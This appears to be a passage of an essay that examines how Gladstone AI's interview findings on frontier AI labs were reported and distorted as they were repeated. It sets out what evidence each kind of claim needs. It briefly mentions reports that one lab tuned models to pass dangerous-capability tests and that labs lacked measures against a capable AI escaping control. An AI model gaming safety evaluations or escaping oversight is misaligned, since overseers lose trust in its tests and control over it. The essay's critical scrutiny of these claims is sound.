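Perrigo then describes one individual's worry about an unspecified lab's "lax approach to safety", which came from a wish not to slow down. He attributes the phrase to the authors, so readers don't know what words the employee used. A second individual thought their lab had too few measures to stop a highly capable AI system from escaping its control. Others were concerned about cybersecurity. An expert with "direct knowledge" of one lab's practices judged that it was gaming its safety evaluations, the tests for dangerous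 capabilities, by adjusting its models to pass them.

The headline is true if just two employees have this fear. Most readers would take it to mean that the fear is common among employees, but the article doesn't report how many have it. Worried people may also have been easier to reach. Jeremie Harris told Perrigo that Gladstone had served as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe, and researchers without such doubts had little reason to contact it.

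### The poll of a handful

Edouard Harris, the lead author of the Gladstone report, wrote on Twitter that the team had "quietly polled a handful of frontier AI researchers" in December 2023, asking how likely it was that the world would end up on a path to a catastrophic AI outcome during 2024. The answers ranged from 4% to 20%, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces Harris's thread in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024).

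A range from a handful of people gives only their two most extreme opinions. The thread omits how many people answered, how Gladstone chose them and how many declined. By contrast, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of AI researchers gives the number of respondents (2,778), the response rate (15%) and the steps the organisers took to reduce non-response bias. Readers can therefore see that the survey lacks answers from 85% of the people contacted.

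The question was also hard to interpret. Mowshowitz would call 4% to 20% "crazy high" as the chance in one year of a catastrophe that threatened humanity's survival. If "catastrophic" means at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage, the definition he attributes to Anthropic, his own estimate would be at the low end of that range. He also pointed out that an election result might count as "global and irreversible", the wording he takes from the report. The researchers may have had quite different events in mind when they gave their figures.

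No disaster that most people would call an AI catastrophe happened in 2024. This is weak evidence against the estimates, because someone who said 20% also thought there was an 80% chance that nothing would happen. The question in the thread was also about being "on a path to" a catastrophe, so a respondent could still say that the world got onto that path in 2024.

### A conversation at third hand

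In June 2024 Gladstone's founders also took their findings to The Washington Times (2024). Edouard Harris told the newspaper that an insider had relayed a conversation between an AI worker and a security official at a lab. The official reportedly said the lab wasn't concerned about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling its work had appeared. The Harris brothers found this baffling, since a thief has good reason to hide what was stolen.

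The official's remark passed from the worker, possibly through a colleague, to the insider, then to Edouard Harris and then to the newspaper. If the insider was in the room, two people retold it before it reached print, and otherwise at least three did. If each of them had an 80% chance of preserving its sense, a figure invented for illustration, the newspaper's version would be right 64% of the time with two retellings and 51% with three. The retellings could, for example, have turned an official who said "we look for copies of our models, among other things, and we haven't seen any" into one who thought that looking for copies was enough.

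The newspaper introduces the story by saying that security professionals "do not seem to fully understand the threat", a view it attributes to "some", but the story is about one official at one unnamed lab. Even if the anecdote is entirely accurate, it shows only that the official had a bad reason for feeling safe, and the lab's defences might have been excellent.

An interviewer who hears a story like this can ask whether the insider was present and request an introduction to the worker, who can say what question the official was answering. If neither will help, the interviewer can still use the story to come up with questions for other labs, such as how they would find out if someone stole a model. A researcher who publishes the story should label it second-hand.

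### What the companies and critics said

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic did not immediately respond to TIME's requests for comment, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to The Washington Times either. Google DeepMind sent the newspaper a statement that it takes security seriously and that safety has "always been a core element" of its work. The statement did not address any specific allegation, but Gladstone would not say which lab each problem came from, so no company could tell whether it was being accused. Confidentiality protects interviewees, but it also lets the company responsible avoid answering and spreads the blame to its competitors.

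The State Department told the newspaper that Gladstone's assessment was one of many sources it might consult and did not explicitly represent the US government's views.

Mowshowitz already believed most of the report's claims about the labs, and he knew from other sources that many lab employees had these concerns. But he called the quoted statements "anecdata" and thought the report would fail to convince an informed sceptic. Of about 200 people, three had voiced alarm about their labs' lack of measures against losing control of AI. A sceptic could assume that these were the three most worried people and that the other 197 thought things were fine. He wanted to know what percentage of those asked thought their lab was unprepared.

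This was the right thing to ask for, but 200 is the wrong denominator. A Canadian official or a cloud provider's employee can't say whether a lab is prepared, so the three should be compared with the number of lab staff who answered the question. Three people would be 3% of 100 but 15% of 20. Three is also only the number of people quoted, and others may have said the same.

A commenter speaking for the authors thanked Mowshowitz and corrected one point, explaining that the report's figures for the computing power above which developers would need a licence were examples, not recommendations. The commenter did not give the percentages.

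Jeremie Harris defended the choice of interviewees to GZERO Media, saying the team had spoken to executives, policy staff, safety teams and capabilities teams at top labs, and had deliberately sought out people who were sceptical about the risks. The team also held workshops where government specialists in weapons of mass destruction tried to find faults in its analysis. Edouard Harris wrote in his thread that the team began with concerns but "no preconceptions", looked for reasons to change its mind and found the opposite.

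If that is how they worked, their process was better than the quotations suggest. A short methods table would have shown this by listing how many people they approached in each type of team, how many agreed, and what the sceptics said, and it could have done so without naming the labs. Jeremie Harris also told GZERO Media that conversations with friends at the labs, including OpenAI, had partly shaped the founders' views of AI progress before they won the contract. These friendships probably got them better access, and readers of an interview study need to know about them.

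### How a finding changes as people repeat it

Some of these changes come down to a few words. A common one is the step from what interviewees said to what labs do. Perrigo quotes two neighbouring sentences from Gladstone's report. The first attributes the view that lab security is inadequate to "the private judgment of many of their own technical staff". The second begins "Given the current state of frontier lab security" and concludes that attempts to steal models would probably succeed, if they hadn't already. The staff's judgement has turned into an established fact within two sentences. By June, The Washington Times was writing that investigators "found minimal security measures and cavalier attitudes about safety". A sentence that the published evidence supports would be:

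Technical staff at several unnamed AI labs told Gladstone AI that their employers' security could not stop a sophisticated thief.

Another is the step from a worry to a fact. Harris and colleagues write in their executive summary that "the prospect of inadequate security" at the labs raises the risk of theft. Claims Journal (2024), which covers the insurance industry, reported this as a concern that "inadequate security at frontier AI labs increases the risk". Dropping "the prospect of" turns a possibility into a description of the labs. A faithful paraphrase could be just as short:

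"If security at frontier labs is inadequate, thieves could steal the most advanced AI systems, the authors warn."

Authors can make this mistake about their own work. According to the March report, thefts would probably succeed "if they have not already". In June, Edouard Harris told The Washington Times that what American developers were building was "being stolen on a routine basis". He may have learned more by then, since the company had recently met more insiders. He may also have meant ideas and code as well as finished models. But the article gives no source for the claim, and Mowshowitz had noted in March that there were no reports of anyone stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

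Findings also slip from the past into the present. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study of people who work on AI safety, avoids this by stating that the interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024 and represent participants' "views at the time". Many of them expected the first human-level AI to be a scaled-up version of current language models with some additions. Someone who cited this today as "AI safety researchers expect" would be passing off opinions from the era of GPT-4 as current ones. The accurate version keeps the date and the group:

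"Many of the people interviewed for the study in 2023 and early 2024 expected the first human-level AI to be a scaled-up language model."

Even here, the summary counts people only as "many" and "a smaller handful", so a reader can't tell whether the split was 14 to 3 or 9 to 5.

Gladstone's interviews are harder to date. Gladstone worked on the plan for thirteen months and finished it in February 2024, but VentureBeat reported that the work began in October 2022, which would make it sixteen months. A weakness that an employee described could have been more than a year old when the plan came out. Citing the plan in late 2026 as evidence of the labs' current security would be a mistake, whether their security has improved or worsened since.

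Finally, a claim can be attributed to a more authoritative source than the one that made it. The cover page of Gladstone's report states that its authors' views aren't those of the US government. The Washington Times called them "U.S. government-backed researchers", which is defensible, but a later writer could easily turn this into "The State Department has found that AI labs are failing to protect their models." That would be false, because the department hired a company that reported what some lab employees thought. Gladstone AI itself later used the phrase "State Department-commissioned" in a press release for a guide to AI policy for Congress, which pressed for urgent improvements to the labs' practices. A congressional aide could easily take this for the department's endorsement.

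### The least evidence each claim needs

A few interviews with actual lab employees, reported with the date and the question asked, are enough to show that some employees think their employer's security is too weak, because the interviewees are respondents describing their own opinions. Gladstone's report meets this standard if readers trust its account of who was interviewed. Showing that most employees think so also requires the number of people invited, the number who answered that question, and some reason to believe that those who declined weren't less concerned about security. Without these, the interviews support only a claim about "some" employees.

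A claim about what an organisation does needs support from at least two people who were in a position to see it and didn't hear about it from each other, or from one such person and a record. As far as Perrigo's account shows, the allegation that a lab was gaming its evaluations rests on one expert. The expert's "direct knowledge" is a good sign, but the judgement that the lab was gaming its tests is partly an interpretation, since engineers might adjust a model after a failed test to fix the problem. The training records, or a second engineer who could say whether the team had seen the questions in advance, would help show which explanation is right. Until then, the evidence supports the claim that an expert with direct knowledge of one lab believed it was gaming its evaluations, but it doesn't support any claim about labs in general.

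The same minimum applies to governments. Dean Ball has described how his office handled other agencies' comments on the AI Action Plan. A writer can report his account as fact once an official at one of those agencies, or a draft with the comments marked, confirms it. Until then, the writer has to attribute it to Ball.

Claims about why somebody made a decision need the most evidence. Harris and colleagues write in their executive summary that competitive pressures push labs to speed up their work in ways that harm safety and security. This may well be right, and the employee who described a lax approach to safety at one lab gave the same reason. But that employee may not have been in the meetings where managers set the schedule. The schedule would have looked the same if the managers had believed that further testing wouldn't find anything.

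To support the claim that competitive pressure led managers to cut testing short, a writer needs at least an account from someone who took part in one such decision, dates showing that the pressure came before it, and one piece of evidence that would be surprising if the managers had simply been satisfied with the tests. That evidence could be a message in which a manager refuses a request for another week of testing because a competitor is about to release a model. Without this kind of support, a writer can report only that lab staff blame competition.
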